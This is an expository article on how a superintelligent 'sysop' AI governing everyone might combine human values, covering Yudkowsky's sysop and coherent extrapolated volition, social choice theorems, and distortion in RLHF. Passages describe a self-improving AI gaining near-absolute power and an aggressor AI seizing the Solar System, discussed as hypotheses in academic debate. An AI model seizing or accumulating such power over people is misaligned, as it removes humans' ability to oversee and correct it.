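# Whose Values Should a Governing Superintelligence Serve? Aggregated Preferences, Extrapolated Volition and Individual Domains

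## One AI governing everyone, and the question of whom it serves

Suppose a single artificial intelligence, far more capable than any person or government, sets the basic rules under which everyone lives. Around 2001, people discussing this possibility on internet mailing lists called such an AI a "sysop", short for system operator, the person who administers a shared computer. A sysop would decide matters now settled through law and politics, such as what people may do to one another and how much of the world each of them may use. People disagree about these matters, so a sysop meant to serve them needs a procedure for turning the wishes of billions of individuals into one set of actions. Choosing that procedure is a problem in ethics and in social choice theory, the study of how groups combine their members' views into decisions.

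### The sysop scenario

*Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001) described the sysop, an operating system for all the matter in human space, as an extreme use of "Friendly AI". Eliezer Yudkowsky, then a research fellow at the non-profit Singularity Institute (later the Machine Intelligence Research Institute), used this name for AI that benefits humans and does not harm them, even after it has improved itself far beyond human ability. He thought the first self-improving AI would most likely pass human level very quickly, develop nanotechnology and so hold nearly absolute physical power over the world. That AI would have to decide what to do with its power, and one option was to become or build a sysop.

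An ordinary operating system divides a computer's memory among programs and stops them from overwriting each other's share. The sysop would do the same for people. Nobody could kill, harm or alter another person without that person's permission, because any attempt would fail, just as an attempt to violate conservation of momentum does. The sysop would also grant requests, including a request to become superintelligent, but it would refuse to kill someone on another's behalf, to give anyone more than their share of the Solar System's resources, or to "upload" people (move their minds onto computers) against their will.

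The sysop would leave nearly everything else alone. Yudkowsky imagined a man who hates interference and does as he likes with the matter he controls. The man notices the sysop only when he tries to turn some of that matter into a laser aimed at a neighbour's house and gets the equivalent of an error message. Each individual would decide whether life is better than death, so the sysop would probably not stop a person who chose to die. Later that year, when others on the lists proposed names like "Custodian" and "Steward", Yudkowsky objected in *Re: The Politics of Dancing* (2001) that these words suggest human political authority, while a sysop would have no wish to boss anyone around.

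Much of the picture comes from Greg Egan's science-fiction novel *Diaspora*. Most humans in the novel are uploads who live as "citizens" in "polises", computers perhaps a few metres across that each hold trillions of minds. A new mind becomes a citizen once it is self-aware, and from then on the polis makes it impossible, at the deepest level, for anyone to intervene in that mind without its consent. Under this rule, a citizen who goes mad may spend thousands of subjective years in pain, too damaged to authorise help. When Yudkowsky quoted the passage, he added questions in brackets, asking how one defines "self-aware" and "consent", and why the citizen had not authorised help in advance.

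### Two arguments for a single overseer

Egan's future has many polises and no overseer. Yudkowsky doubted that such an arrangement could last. In his scenario, each self-improving AI becomes the operating system of its own polis, and people choose which polis's rules to live under. Most of these AIs are good and a few care only about themselves, but he argued that with enough of them, one will eventually be an aggressor. It then takes over everyone in the Solar System who is not already protected by another superintelligence.

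He gave no figures, but if each new AI has an independent chance *p* of being an aggressor, the chance that *n* of them include at least one is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. With *p* at 1%, that is 63% after 100 AIs and more than 99% after 500. This assumes that *p* stays roughly constant. If the existing superintelligences could inspect each newcomer, and *p* fell fast enough, the total risk might stay small forever. But a group of AIs that controls which new minds may be created is already doing much of a sysop's job.

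Better defences would create a different problem, which Yudkowsky considered worse. If no weapon could break into a polis, a ruling class inside it could create countless conscious beings and torture them, and nobody outside could stop them. He called this the "hell polis". Under a sysop, communities could still set their own rules on top of the underlying system, but the system would step in if anyone tried to create and abuse another sentient being (one that can feel).

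Yudkowsky did not claim to know whether attack or defence would be stronger at the limit of technology, and the two arguments are meant to cover both cases. They are weaker in an intermediate case, where a polis can hold out against any one attacker but not against all its neighbours together. A coalition could then deter conquest and also force its way into a hell polis, provided its members could agree to act. The hell polis argument also depends on the moral premise that the suffering of strangers in a closed community gives outsiders a reason to intervene. Few people would reject that premise for torture, but it is less obvious for milder wrongs.

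### A prediction that depends on facts

The sysop was not a principle of Yudkowsky's ethics, and he held that programmers should not decide for or against one. The AI should work out whether a sysop is desirable from its moral starting points and the facts, some of which nobody yet knows. When a correspondent asked whether the inhabitants could ever leave, Yudkowsky replied in *Re: Sysop vs. Liberty* (2001) that a sysop is a Friendly superintelligence that has concluded that this arrangement works best, and that it would drop the arrangement if it failed or turned out to be unnecessary. In the December post he called the scenario "a *prediction*, not a *decision*", useful mainly because it shows that war between superhuman beings has at least one solution people can understand.

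*Creating Friendly AI* lists several claims that, if true, would favour many independent civilisations: that no single entity can be trusted with power, that relying on a single system is unsafe, and that people who hate sysops would suffer more frustration than the victims of hell polises. Yudkowsky calls all the claims on the list factual. But one of them, that it is morally unacceptable to impose any single underlying rule, does not look like a factual claim about consequences, and someone who believes it will not change their mind because of better predictions.

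The case for a governing AI depends most on whether it can be trusted with power. Yudkowsky argued that humans abuse power because evolution gave them the tendency, and that a designed mind need not have it. He recommended that the AI acquire such power only if this argument is right.

The futurist Anders Sandberg raised different objections to the scenario, which *Re: Sysops and enlightened despots* (Atkins, 2001) quotes and answers. He compared the sysop to an enlightened despot, who needs accurate information about everybody's preferences. Sandberg argued that the amount of this information is of the same order as all the information processing in the society, so the society must either stop growing or spend most of its resources on monitoring itself. He added that some threats may be undecidable, meaning that no finite computation can establish whether they are dangerous. Brian Atkins,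 also of the Singularity Institute, replied that the sysop would only need to be as intelligent as the most intelligent being under it, could place copies of itself wherever people went, and could simulate anything it met to find out what it does. The copies are a fair answer to the worry about growth, but simulation is a poor answer to undecidability, because running a program for a million steps does not reveal what it will do on the next step.

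In the thread *Re: fluffy funny or hungry beaver?*, one participant objects more bluntly that absolute control and absolute enforcement are intrinsically evil, whatever the character of the "deity" in charge. Another participant replies by asking whether the laws of physics are intrinsically evil. The comparison is limited because some person or procedure chooses a sysop's rules, whereas nobody chose the laws of physics, and those laws do not favour anyone's idea of a good life. Even the minimal sysop, which only prevents people from harming each other, needs a definition of harm, consent and personhood, and Yudkowsky's own bracketed questions about Egan's polis concern two of these.

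### What Fred wants

Serving even one person is hard, because doing what he asks may not get him what he wants. Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, gives the example of Fred, who faces two boxes, A and B, exactly one of which contains a diamond. Fred wants the diamond, guesses it is in box A, and asks a friend for box A. The friend knows the diamond is in box B. If the friend hands over box A, Fred gets what he asked for, but Yudkowsky's intuition is that the friend has not helped him.

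Fred's *decision* is his request for box A. His *volition* is what he would choose if he knew more and had reflected, which is box B. Yudkowsky's example uses only these two terms, but studying voting and markets requires a third, *preference*, which is a person's actual, current ranking of outcomes. Fred ranks box A above box B.

Fred would rank "a diamond" above "an empty box" both before and after anyone opened the boxes. His case is easy because this preference is stable and his mistake concerns a plain fact, so correcting one belief is enough to get from his decision to his volition. Yudkowsky describes what goes wrong with box A in four ways: Fred will be disappointed, he will predictably wish he had chosen the other box, he wanted "the box containing the diamond" all along, and he would have picked B had he known. All four descriptions are true of Fred, but in other cases some can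 be true while others are false. Someone may be quite content with a life they would never have chosen with full information, and then their contentment and their informed choice support opposite conclusions about what they wanted.

Yudkowsky next imagines Fred as a hunter-gatherer who has never heard of AI and asks what code Fred would want a Friendly AI to run. Fred would need years of education to answer, and by then he might reject many of the beliefs he grew up with. It is no longer clear that today's Fred would recognise this educated Fred. But today's Fred still has wishes that bear on the question. He would not want an AI to fill the solar system with paperclips, even though he may not know what a paperclip or a solar system is.

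Someone who knows a person's volition must also decide how to act on it. Fred's friend could advise him, open the boxes and let him look, hand him box B, destroy box A, secretly move the diamond, or let him make the mistake and learn. Several of these get Fred his diamond, but they leave him with very different amounts of control over his own life.

### Protection, a say and self-rule

A sysop can protect a being from harm, count its wishes when setting the common rules, or let it decide about its own life. These are three different roles for the being, and people often confuse them when arguing about whom the AI should serve. A *moral patient* is a being whose welfare matters for its own sake, which is a reason to protect it. The *constituency* is the set of beings whose wishes count in setting the common rules.

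Present law separates these roles. It protects a six-year-old but gives the child no vote and lets the child decide little. An adult on the losing side of a referendum has had a say but must live with a result they opposed. Egan's mad citizen keeps the right to decide and so gets no protection from his own condition. In *Re: Singurapture* (2001), a post to the mailing list, Yudkowsky held that people should not rewire an advanced Friendly AI's mind without permission, even if the AI is not a citizen. On that view, a being can have a veto over changes to itself without belonging to the body that makes the rules. So an argument for protecting animals, say, does not by itself show that a sysop should count their wishes, and the sysop may still have a duty to care for them if they are left out of the constituency.

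### Three questions for any procedure, and three answers

In *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence* (2020), Seth Baum of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute considers every AI that takes its ethics from society, from self-driving cars to a superintelligence that runs the world. He breaks the design of a procedure for doing this into three questions.

*Standing* refers to whose views the AI includes. If a car learns how to drive only from its occupants, only they have standing, so the car may drive fast and pollute more, harming everyone else.

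*Measurement* is the problem of how the AI finds out what those views are. Baum imagines an environmentalist who drives fast. The AI would learn to hurry if it watched her drive, but to save energy if it gave her a questionnaire. Either could reasonably be called her real view. He also cites a review of 41 studies of how much people discount future gains and losses, in which the measured rates range from −6% to infinity. A negative rate means the future matters more than the present, and an infinite rate means it does not matter at all. Baum attributes much of this variation to how the rates were measured. An AI that works with volitions must also measure views that nobody yet holds.

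*Aggregation* is the question of how the AI combines the views into one. In the American presidential elections of 2000 and 2016, one candidate won the popular vote but the other won the electoral college, so the rule for combining the ballots decided who took office.

Baum insists that designers must answer all three questions before the AI starts, and cannot "let the AI figure it out", because the answers determine how it would figure anything out. The procedure may later revise its own membership, but the original members make the revision, as when American men voted to give women the vote. A narrow constituency can widen itself, as this one did, but the people outside had to depend on the goodwill of those inside. Baum concludes that social choice at most reduces how much designers impose their own ethics, and that deciding who counts can matter more than deciding to consult society.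 Even a reduction is worth something, particularly to people who do not share the designers' ethics.

Basing an AI's conduct on society's values also gives people a reason to tamper with those values. *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics* (Baum, 2024) examines how they might do it. The institute's summary of the paper lists fertility policy and genocide among the ways to change who makes up the society.

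Proposals for how a sysop should decide fall into three broad families. Under preference aggregation, the AI measures how people now rank the possible outcomes and combines their rankings into one collective choice by a fixed rule. Under coherent extrapolated volition, which Yudkowsky proposed in 2004, the AI works out what humankind would want if people knew more, had thought more and had grown up further together, and it acts where those wishes agree. Under individual domains, the AI gives each person a share of space, matter or computing power to run as they choose (an equal share of the Solar System, in Yudkowsky's 2001 sketch) and enforces a few rules within and between all the domains.

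## Adding up the preferences people already have

Preference aggregation is attractive mainly because it relies on what people say they want. If a woman wants to spend her life farming, the AI counts that preference, and nobody has to work out whether a wiser version of her would want something else. Any theory of people's better selves has to specify which learning and which reflection make a self better, and whoever specifies this gains influence over everyone the theory describes. Aggregation gives designers less of this influence. It is also easier to check, because the woman can read and correct the preferences the AI has recorded for her, whereas she cannot check a claim about what she would want after another century of thought.

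An AI can take people at their word without obeying their mistaken requests. If it collects their preferences about outcomes and uses its own knowledge to predict which actions lead to those outcomes, it will give Fred the box with the diamond without working out what an improved Fred would want. Combining Fred's preferences with those of people who want something else is harder.

### Harsanyi's theorem

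In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi published a theorem that many people read as a proof that a group's preferences must be a weighted sum of its members' preferences. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, restate it for an AI that serves everyone. It assumes that each person's preferences, including preferences between lotteries, are consistent enough for numbers to represent them. Each outcome has a number, its *utility*, and the person prefers whichever lottery has the higher average utility. The AI's own preferences must be consistent in the same way, and they must respect unanimity: if everyone prefers *x* to *y*, so does the AI. People must also agree about how likely the various outcomes are. It then follows that the AI's utility function is

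*U*(*x*) = *w*₁*U*₁(*x*) + *w*₂*U*₂(*x*) + … + *w*ₙ*U*ₙ(*x*)

where *U*ᵢ is the utility function of person *i*, and *w*ᵢ is a fixed weight that does not depend on the outcome.

Critch (2017), in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, gives a geometric argument for two people that shows where the weights come from. Each policy the AI could follow can be plotted as a point, with one person's expected utility on the horizontal axis and the other's on the vertical axis. The AI can choose between two policies at random, so the region of available points includes the straight line between any two of them, and its boundary has no dents. If a policy is *Pareto optimal*, meaning the AI cannot improve it for one person without making the other worse off, its point lies on the region's outer edge, and a straight line can touch the region there without cutting into it. The slope of that line gives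 the ratio of the two weights.

The theorem does not determine what the weights should be. As Critch notes, a policy that serves one person and ignores the other is also Pareto optimal. It corresponds to weights of 1 and 0, so requiring Pareto optimality does not rule out dictatorship. Harsanyi argued separately for equal weights by considering what someone would choose if they had an equal chance of being anyone. Equal weights per person make the number of persons matter a great deal, which becomes awkward if some minds can copy themselves. They are also meaningful only if everyone's utilities are measured on the same scale.

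### When the AI has only rankings

Choices between lotteries show how strongly a person prefers one outcome to another. If someone is indifferent between getting Z for certain and a gamble with a 60% chance of Y and a 40% chance of X, then Z lies 60% of the way from X to Y on their scale. Elections usually collect only rankings. In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow considered rules that turn any possible set of individual rankings into a complete group ranking without cycles. He required the group to rank A above B whenever everyone does. He also required "independence of irrelevant alternatives", which means that the group's ranking of A against B depends only on how individuals rank A against B, whatever they think of C. Arrow proved that with three or more options, the only rules that satisfy all of these conditions are dictatorships, in which the group's ranking always follows one particular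 person's.

In practice, designers give up independence, which leaves them many rules to choose from. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) shows how much the choice of rule matters with an example of 23 voters. Four voters rank the options ABC, four ACB, nine BCA, four CAB and two CBA.

- The *Borda count* gives an option two points for each first place and one for each second place. C wins with 25 points, against 24 for B and 20 for A.
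- *Instant runoff* removes the option with the fewest first places, which is C, and A then beats B by 12 to 11.
- *Ranked pairs* looks at the majority for each pair. Majorities prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, which is a cycle. The rule drops the narrowest majority, A over B, and B wins.

Each option wins under one of the rules, though no voter has changed their mind.

### Ann, Bob and Cem

An AI can get around Arrow's theorem by using how strongly people prefer each option, but only if it can compare those strengths between people. Suppose Ann, Bob and Cem must all live with the same option, X, Y or Z.

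| | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann's values | 100 | 0 | 40 |
| Bob's values | 0 | 10 | 6 |
| Cem's values | 0 | 10 | 6 |
| Sum of the raw values | 100 | 20 | 52 |
| Sum after rescaling each person to run from 0 to 1 | 1 | 2 | 1.6 |
| Product, with everyone's worst outcome at 0 | 0 | 0 | 1,440 |

The raw sum picks X, the rescaled sum picks Y, and the product picks Z.

The raw sum makes sense if one unit means the same for everyone. For example, X might be an operation that saves Ann's life, and Y a more convenient bus route for Bob and Cem. But Harsanyi's premises give no basis for comparing one person's units with another's. A person's choices don't determine the zero or the unit of their utility scale, much as a temperature can be given in Celsius or Fahrenheit. Bob would make the same choices if his values were 0, 1,000 and 600, and then the raw sum would pick Y.

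Rescaling removes this freedom by assuming that the gap between best and worst matters equally for everyone, for the bus passengers as much as for the patient. It also makes the result depend on the list of options, so whoever draws up the list could change the outcome by adding an option nobody would choose. Suppose the list also includes W, which Ann values at 0 and which Bob and Cem value at −90. W stretches Bob's and Cem's scales, so for each of them X now scores 0.9, Y scores 1 and Z scores 0.96. The totals become 2.8 for X, 2 for Y and 2.32 for Z, so X wins.

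The product is called *Nash welfare*, after the mathematician John Nash, and it favours options that leave everyone with something. If all of Bob's values were 100 times as large, every product would be too, and the same option would win, so the AI does not need to compare his unit with Ann's. It does need a zero point for each person. If zero lies 20 points below everyone's worst option, the products are 48,000 for X, 18,000 for Y and 40,560 for Z, and X wins.

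Under Harsanyi's theorem, Z can tie for first place but can never win alone, whatever the weights. All three people are indifferent between Z and a lottery with a 40% chance of X and a 60% chance of Y, since Ann expects 40 either way, and Bob and Cem each expect 6. Any weighted sum therefore puts Z's score 40% of the way from Y's score to X's. People who think Z is clearly best, because it leaves nobody badly off, must reject one of Harsanyi's premises. They could say, for instance, that a group may prefer a guaranteed compromise to a gamble even when every member is indifferent between the two.

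A superintelligent AI could measure much more than a questionnaire can, such as how people's brains respond when they get what they want. It would still need a rule for which response in Ann equals which response in Bob. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that some comparisons are easy, such as one person's severe illness against another's inconvenience in wearing a mask. But they argue that every comparison between people needs a moral justification, which utility theory cannot provide. If they are right, aggregation still depends on the designers' own ethics, because somebody has to choose the scale.

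### Misreporting

Under the rescaled sum, Y wins and Ann gets her worst outcome. If she claims to value Z at 99 instead of 40, Z's total rises to 2.19 and beats Y's 2. She then gets an option she values at 40. Bob and Cem can block this by claiming that Z is worthless to them. If everyone reasons like this, the AI ends up adding numbers that don't reflect anyone's actual preferences.

The philosopher Allan Gibbard (in 1973) and the economist Mark Satterthwaite (in 1975) proved that this weakness is general. If a rule picks one winner from people's rankings without using chance, and at least three options can win, then either the rule is a dictatorship or someone can sometimes do better by submitting a false ranking.

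For some narrower problems, there are rules that give people no reason to lie about their preferences. Conitzer and colleagues imagine three people who rate an AI's answer from 0 to 10. One person thinks it deserves a 3 and expects the other two to give it a 6. If the AI takes the mean, honest ratings give 5, but this person can pull the result down to 4 by reporting 0. If the AI takes the median, the result is 6 either way. The median works here because the possible results lie along a line and each person wants a result close to their own view. People who label data for training language models may also misreport, and *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) mentions a method for this setting that takes a median of several statistical estimates and is approximately proof against manipulation. Drawing one person at random and granting their first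 choice also gives people no reason to lie, but with Ann, Bob and Cem it would never select the compromise, which is nobody's first choice.

The theorem concerns rules that work on reports, so it doesn't cover an AI that reads preferences directly from people's brains. But people would still have a reason to change what they want. Suppose Ann could take a drug that makes her value Z at 99. By her present values she should take it, because it would change the result from Y (worth 0 to her) to Z (worth 40). Parents and political movements could do the same to others by teaching them to want things strongly. Baum describes cruder ways to manipulate aggregate values. An AI could try to discount preferences that people adopted for strategic reasons, but it would then be judging how people came by their preferences instead of simply taking them as they are.

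Bargaining gives people further reasons to mislead. Critch points out that they may exaggerate how well they would do without an agreement to demand more weight. A mind-reading AI could detect this too, but people would have to trust its readings, which they could not check the way they can check a ballot count.

### Preferences shaped by deprivation

In Aesop's fable, a fox that cannot reach some grapes decides they are sour. Jon Elster argued in *Sour Grapes* (1983) that people's wants often shrink in this way to fit what they can get. He asked why satisfying wants should be the test of a just society if the society's own limits produced those wants.

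Suppose Bob and Cem grew up poor and learned not to hope for much, while Ann grew up rich. Their 10 and her 100 may reflect how they grew up, and the raw sum favours Ann because she has always had more. Rescaling helps when deprivation has only weakened a preference, but not when it has changed the order. If Bob has come to rank a new fence above a school place for his daughter, rescaling will still leave the fence ranked higher.

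A defender of aggregation can answer that adaptation is often reasonable. A woman who loses the use of her legs and comes to love chess more than dancing has made no mistake, and an AI that overruled her would insult her. Elster himself distinguished the fox's unconscious adjustment from deliberately shaping one's own desires. The AI could also widen people's options before asking what they prefer. For example, it could offer the school place and record the family's preference after they have seen what schooling is like. This uses only actual preferences, but the AI must choose which opportunities to offer before it asks, so it needs some view of what people are missing.

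In later work, Harsanyi proposed counting the preferences people would have if they knew all the relevant facts and reasoned carefully, instead of the ones their behaviour shows. That handles some cases of deprivation, but it requires a theory of people's better selves, which counting their existing preferences does not.

### Preferences about other people's lives

In *Taking Rights Seriously* (1977), the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin distinguished *personal* preferences, about one's own enjoyment of goods and opportunities, from *external* preferences, about what other people should have. He imagined a town choosing between a swimming pool and a theatre. If citizens who never swim vote for the pool because they admire athletes, the swimmers' claim counts more than once, and the theatre-goers lose to people with nothing at stake. The same problem takes an uglier form when people want members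 of another race to have less.

Suppose Cem's values come entirely from disliking how Ann would live under X. If the AI leaves him out, all three options tie with a rescaled total of 1. If it includes him, X comes last, so his opinion of Ann's life is enough to defeat the option she wants most.

One reply is to exclude such preferences. Harsanyi wanted to leave out spite, envy and malice, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think that his theorem most naturally applies to preferences about one's own welfare. But a rule against all external preferences would also exclude parents' wishes for their children to do well and people's objections to cruelty to strangers. A narrower rule against malice would require the AI to judge people's motives, which are often mixed. Someone who opposes a casino next door may dislike both the noise and gamblers. External preferences can also conflict with personal freedom.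 The economist Amartya Sen showed that when people care about each other's choices, guaranteeing even a small area of private choice can conflict with following preferences that everyone shares.

The wording of a question can also determine which kind of preference the AI collects. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues imagine that most people would say yes if asked whether they would enjoy an AI that writes copyrighted short stories. But many of the same people might think of the authors and say no if asked whether such an AI should exist, all things considered. Both answers are real preferences, so the AI's designers have to decide which to add up.

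### People who disagree about the facts

Harsanyi's theorem assumes that people agree about probabilities. Critch works out what happens when they disagree. In his example, Alice and her partner own a robot that will divide a cake. Each of them values half the cake at 20, the whole cake at 30 and no cake at 0. Alice is 90% sure that the robot's sensors will show a red-tinted cake, and her partner is 90% sure that they will show a green-tinted one. One possible policy gives Alice the whole cake if the sensors show red and gives it to her partner if they show green. Each of them expects 0.9 × 30 = 27 from this policy, so both prefer it to the 20 they would get from half the cake.

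A robot that looks at the cake and then maximises a fixed weighted sum cannot follow this policy. If Alice's weight is between one third and two thirds, it halves the cake whatever colour it sees. If the weights are more uneven, it always gives the whole cake to the person with more weight. To carry out the bet, the robot has to shift weight towards whoever predicted the colour better. Critch proves that this holds for every Pareto optimal policy. The AI must judge each person's prospects by that person's own beliefs, and after observations *o* it must give person *i* a weight proportional to

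*w*ᵢ × *P*ᵢ(*o*)

where *w*ᵢ is the starting weight and *P*ᵢ(*o*) is the probability that the person's beliefs gave to those observations, given what the AI did. If everyone has the same beliefs, the weights never move, and Harsanyi's formula returns.

Small differences in accuracy build up fast. Suppose Alice thinks an event has a 60% chance each day, her partner thinks 50%, and it happens on 60% of days. If they start with equal weights, Alice's weight is more than 7 times her partner's after 100 days, and more than 500 million times after 1,000. A religious community that expected events that never came would lose nearly all its influence over the common rules, including rules on matters where its members had made no mistake.

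Critch replies that everyone would agree to this in advance, because each expects to win the bets. *Servant of Many Masters* (2017), a later paper on the same result, argues that differing beliefs are likely to matter in real negotiations, and that a shared AI may only be possible if all sides find the terms attractive. But the cake bet attracts both people only because at least one of them is wrong. Equal shares would give them 20 each, while the bet gives one person 30 and the other nothing, so the total falls from 40 to 30 whichever colour appears. A superintelligent AI would probably know which colour its own sensors will show. If it told them and they believed it, they would have no reason to bet. If they didn't believe it, the AI would have to choose between honouring a bet when it already knows who will lose and overriding what they both want.

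### Goertzel's blend of present values

The AI researcher Ben Goertzel suggested in 2010 that an AI could work from people's present values without trying to predict improved ones. He called this *coherent aggregated volition*. In *Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness*, Goertzel and Pitt (2012) describe the result as a reasonably compact and consistent set of values that is close to the collective values of humanity.

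They compare Goertzel's proposal with Yudkowsky's using the example of a man who often wants to kill all Martians but deeply wishes to be nonviolent. Both proposals would exclude the desire to kill, Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition because the man aspires to be nonviolent, and Goertzel's version because the desire is presumably rare and does not fit a compact, consistent summary of human values.

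If hatred of Martians were common rather than rare, the summary would probably include it, unless it contradicted something else in the summary. Keeping the summary compact also tends to exclude harmless values that few people hold, such as a small religion's day of rest, because each one makes the summary longer. How many values are left out depends on how the AI weighs closeness against compactness, and somebody has to set that weight too.

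Goertzel and Pitt later preferred the name *coherent blended volition*, because readers took "aggregated" to mean an average. A blend combines the essential elements of each view into a harmonious whole, and the people involved must agree, to some extent, that it contains enough of their own view. This requirement protects minorities better than compactness does, but it also lets a group hold out for more by refusing every blend.

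### What comparisons cannot show

Developers already aggregate preferences on a small scale when they train language models. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers, developers fit one scoring system to everyone's comparisons, and the model learns to give answers with high scores. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) surveys how RLHF handles disagreement. With unlimited data and complete freedom in setting the scores, RLHF ranks answers exactly as a form of Borda count would. Real scoring systems have less freedom because they must also score answers that nobody has compared. As a result, they can even give the lower score to an answer that everyone prefers.

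Comparisons also hide strength of preference. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure the cost by an alignment method's *distortion*. This is the highest average utility that any permitted model could achieve, divided by the average utility of the model that the method produces, in the worst case. A distortion of 1 is perfect, and 3 means that people may get a third of what they could have had. They assume that utilities run from 0 to 1 and that a person prefers answer *x* to answer *y* with probability

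1 / (1 + *e*^(−β(*u*(*x*) − *u*(*y*))))

where a larger β means that people pick their better option more reliably. If each person makes one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(β/2) × (1 + *e*^(−β)) / (1 − *e*^(−β))

when there are many possible answers. That is about 2.5 for β = 5 and about 5 for β = 10, however many people take part.

The proof uses a population much like Ann, Bob and Cem. A small minority values one answer at 1 and all others at 0. The large majority values that answer at 0 and all others at slightly more than 0. With the right group sizes, people split evenly on every pair of answers, so the data don't show that one answer has a far higher average utility. The minority cannot express how much it cares, because each person can only choose an answer.

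RLHF does worse than this minimum, with at least about twice the distortion when β is large. When the trained model must also stay close to the original one, as developers usually require, RLHF's distortion can grow exponentially with β. An alternative, Nash learning from human feedback, trains a model so that no permitted rival would win more than half of the comparisons against it. Gölz and colleagues prove that this method achieves the minimum even with the closeness requirement.

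Better questions would recover some of the missing information. According to Halpern and colleagues, one comparison per person cannot distinguish a population that is indifferent between two answers from one split between strong opposing views, but two comparisons per person can, under mild conditions. *The Sign Estimator* (2025) and Gölz and colleagues both take average utility as the target, and the distinction matters most to people who do not accept that target. An answer worth 2 to everyone has the same average utility as one worth 3 to half the people and 1 to the rest, but many people would prefer the equal one, which also has the higher Nash product.

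All these bounds describe worst cases, and ordinary disagreements may be milder. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, trained a system on comparisons simulated from real people's ratings of four coffees. Their method can serve different groups differently, and it achieves the best possible guarantee for every group at once, even when groups overlap. The average distortion for the worst-off group was 1.08, against 1.28 for Nash learning. In the simplest case, half the people like only one coffee and the other half like only another. Any single policy gives an average utility of one half, while serving each half its favourite gives 1. This works for coffee because one person's cup does not affect another's, but a sysop's basic rules have to be the same for everybody.

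### Whether to aggregate at all

Conitzer and colleagues think designers should use social choice theory openly, because an AI that learns from many people has to combine their views somehow. In one of their proposals, a panel ranks possible answers, an explicit rule combines the rankings, and the AI trains on the result. They expect this approach to make systems fairer and more widely accepted, and they expect a diverse panel to notice things a narrow one would miss.

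The theory also helps designers avoid bad rules. Suppose that 52% of a group prefer a Chinese restaurant to an Indian one, and someone lists the Chinese restaurant's two floors as separate options. If its supporters split evenly, each floor gets 26% and the Indian restaurant wins a plurality vote with 48%. Rules that are *independent of clones* prevent this, but the Borda count is not one of them. This property matters more for a sysop than for a group choosing a restaurant, because an AI that writes its own list of possible futures could produce thousands of near-copies.

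Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reject aggregate preferences as the goal. In their view, preferences are only evidence of what people value, and some people find certain options impossible to compare, so no single utility function describes those people. They add that maximising everyone's preferences centrally is computationally intractable. They also argue that no developer with a realistic chance of building an impartial planner has an incentive to do so, and that a "tyranny of creator values" is the likelier result. They favour many AI systems, each following norms that the affected people have negotiated for its role.

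The computational argument counts against perfect optimisation. It is weaker against a sysop that aims only for a good outcome, or that sets a few basic rules and leaves the rest to markets and private choice. The argument about developers' incentives is stronger, but it applies to every impartial procedure, including extrapolating people's wishes.

Negotiated norms also suit a world with many AIs better than a world with one. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reply that people who cannot agree can often each run their own system with little harm to the others. But nobody can opt out of a sysop's basic rules, so its designers need an answer for people who never agree. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also suggest that an AI could follow the norms people *would* agree on if they negotiated. It would then have to work out choices that nobody has yet made.

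## Extrapolating what humanity would want together

An AI that follows the norms people *would* agree on must predict choices nobody has made. Yudkowsky's 2004 proposal, coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), relies almost entirely on such predictions. The AI acts only where people's extrapolated wishes broadly agree, and leaves a matter open where those wishes conflict or it cannot predict them.

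The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls the general approach *indirect normativity*. In chapter 13 of *Superintelligence* (2014), he argues that designers who choose an AI's final values directly will probably choose badly. No ethical theory has the support of most philosophers, so most philosophers must be wrong. Even the simple theory that only pleasure is good and only pain is bad leaves many questions open, such as whether two identical copies of a brain state contain twice as much pleasure as one. A wrong answer to any one of these questions could be catastrophic. Bostrom suggests that designers instead specify how to find the right standard and let a superintelligence find it, because its beliefs will probably be more accurate than theirs on most topics.

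CEV is his main example. He compares it to "ideal observer" theories in ethics, which define what is good by the judgement of an imagined person who is fully informed, impartial and clear-headed. One can support CEV without defining the good this way, either by treating people's extrapolated wishes as a useful approximation to what is good or for reasons unrelated to ethical theory.

### Four changes to a person

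Yudkowsky defines CEV in a string of short clauses, and the first four describe how the imagined people differ from real ones.

If he "knew more," Fred would choose box B instead of box A. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, Yudkowsky's later restatement of the proposal, gives a more everyday example, in which someone asks a friend to fetch orange juice, and the friend finds only lemonade in the refrigerator and brings that.

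Yudkowsky illustrates what we would want if we "thought faster" with a person who plans to reach a banana using an elaborate system of ropes and sticks. After another week of thought, the person would see and prefer a simple method that needs three ropes and a teddy bear. Yudkowsky also takes the phrase to include thinking better, as people might with more neurons or more computing power.

The phrase "were more the people we wished we were" covers a case in which Fred wants to kill Steve and says it is because Steve hurts people. The AI examines Fred's mind and finds that he hates Steve and made up that reason. Fred also believes that hatred never justifies killing, and he hopes to become a celestial being of pure energy who hates nobody. The AI predicts that his wish to be free of hatred will grow even after he stops believing in celestial beings. When it models Fred with less hatred, he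 is horrified by his plan. The AI concludes that killing Steve is not part of Fred's volition.

In this example the AI strengthens one of Fred's attitudes and weakens another, based on what Fred thinks of each. Yudkowsky prefers this to having programmers write a list of good emotions, because the list would come from the programmers' own judgement, and everyone has such judgement, which the AI can extrapolate. The method gives worse results for a man who despises his own compassion and wishes he were harder. Unless more knowledge or better company would change his mind, the AI has to extrapolate him towards cruelty.

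Yudkowsky's extrapolation includes the condition that we "had grown up farther together" because people change each other. Imagining someone making every decision alone in a padded cell would poorly predict what that person would become. Yudkowsky wants the AI to model human company as well, partly because he thinks some social influences make people kinder. The AI may leave out other influences, such as the most appealing trash-talk television show. Modelling company makes the task much harder, since a prediction about one person then depends on predictions about everyone they would meet. Arbital names three core directions for extrapolating an individual, none of which requires company: more knowledge, more arguments considered, and better self-knowledge with some self-control.

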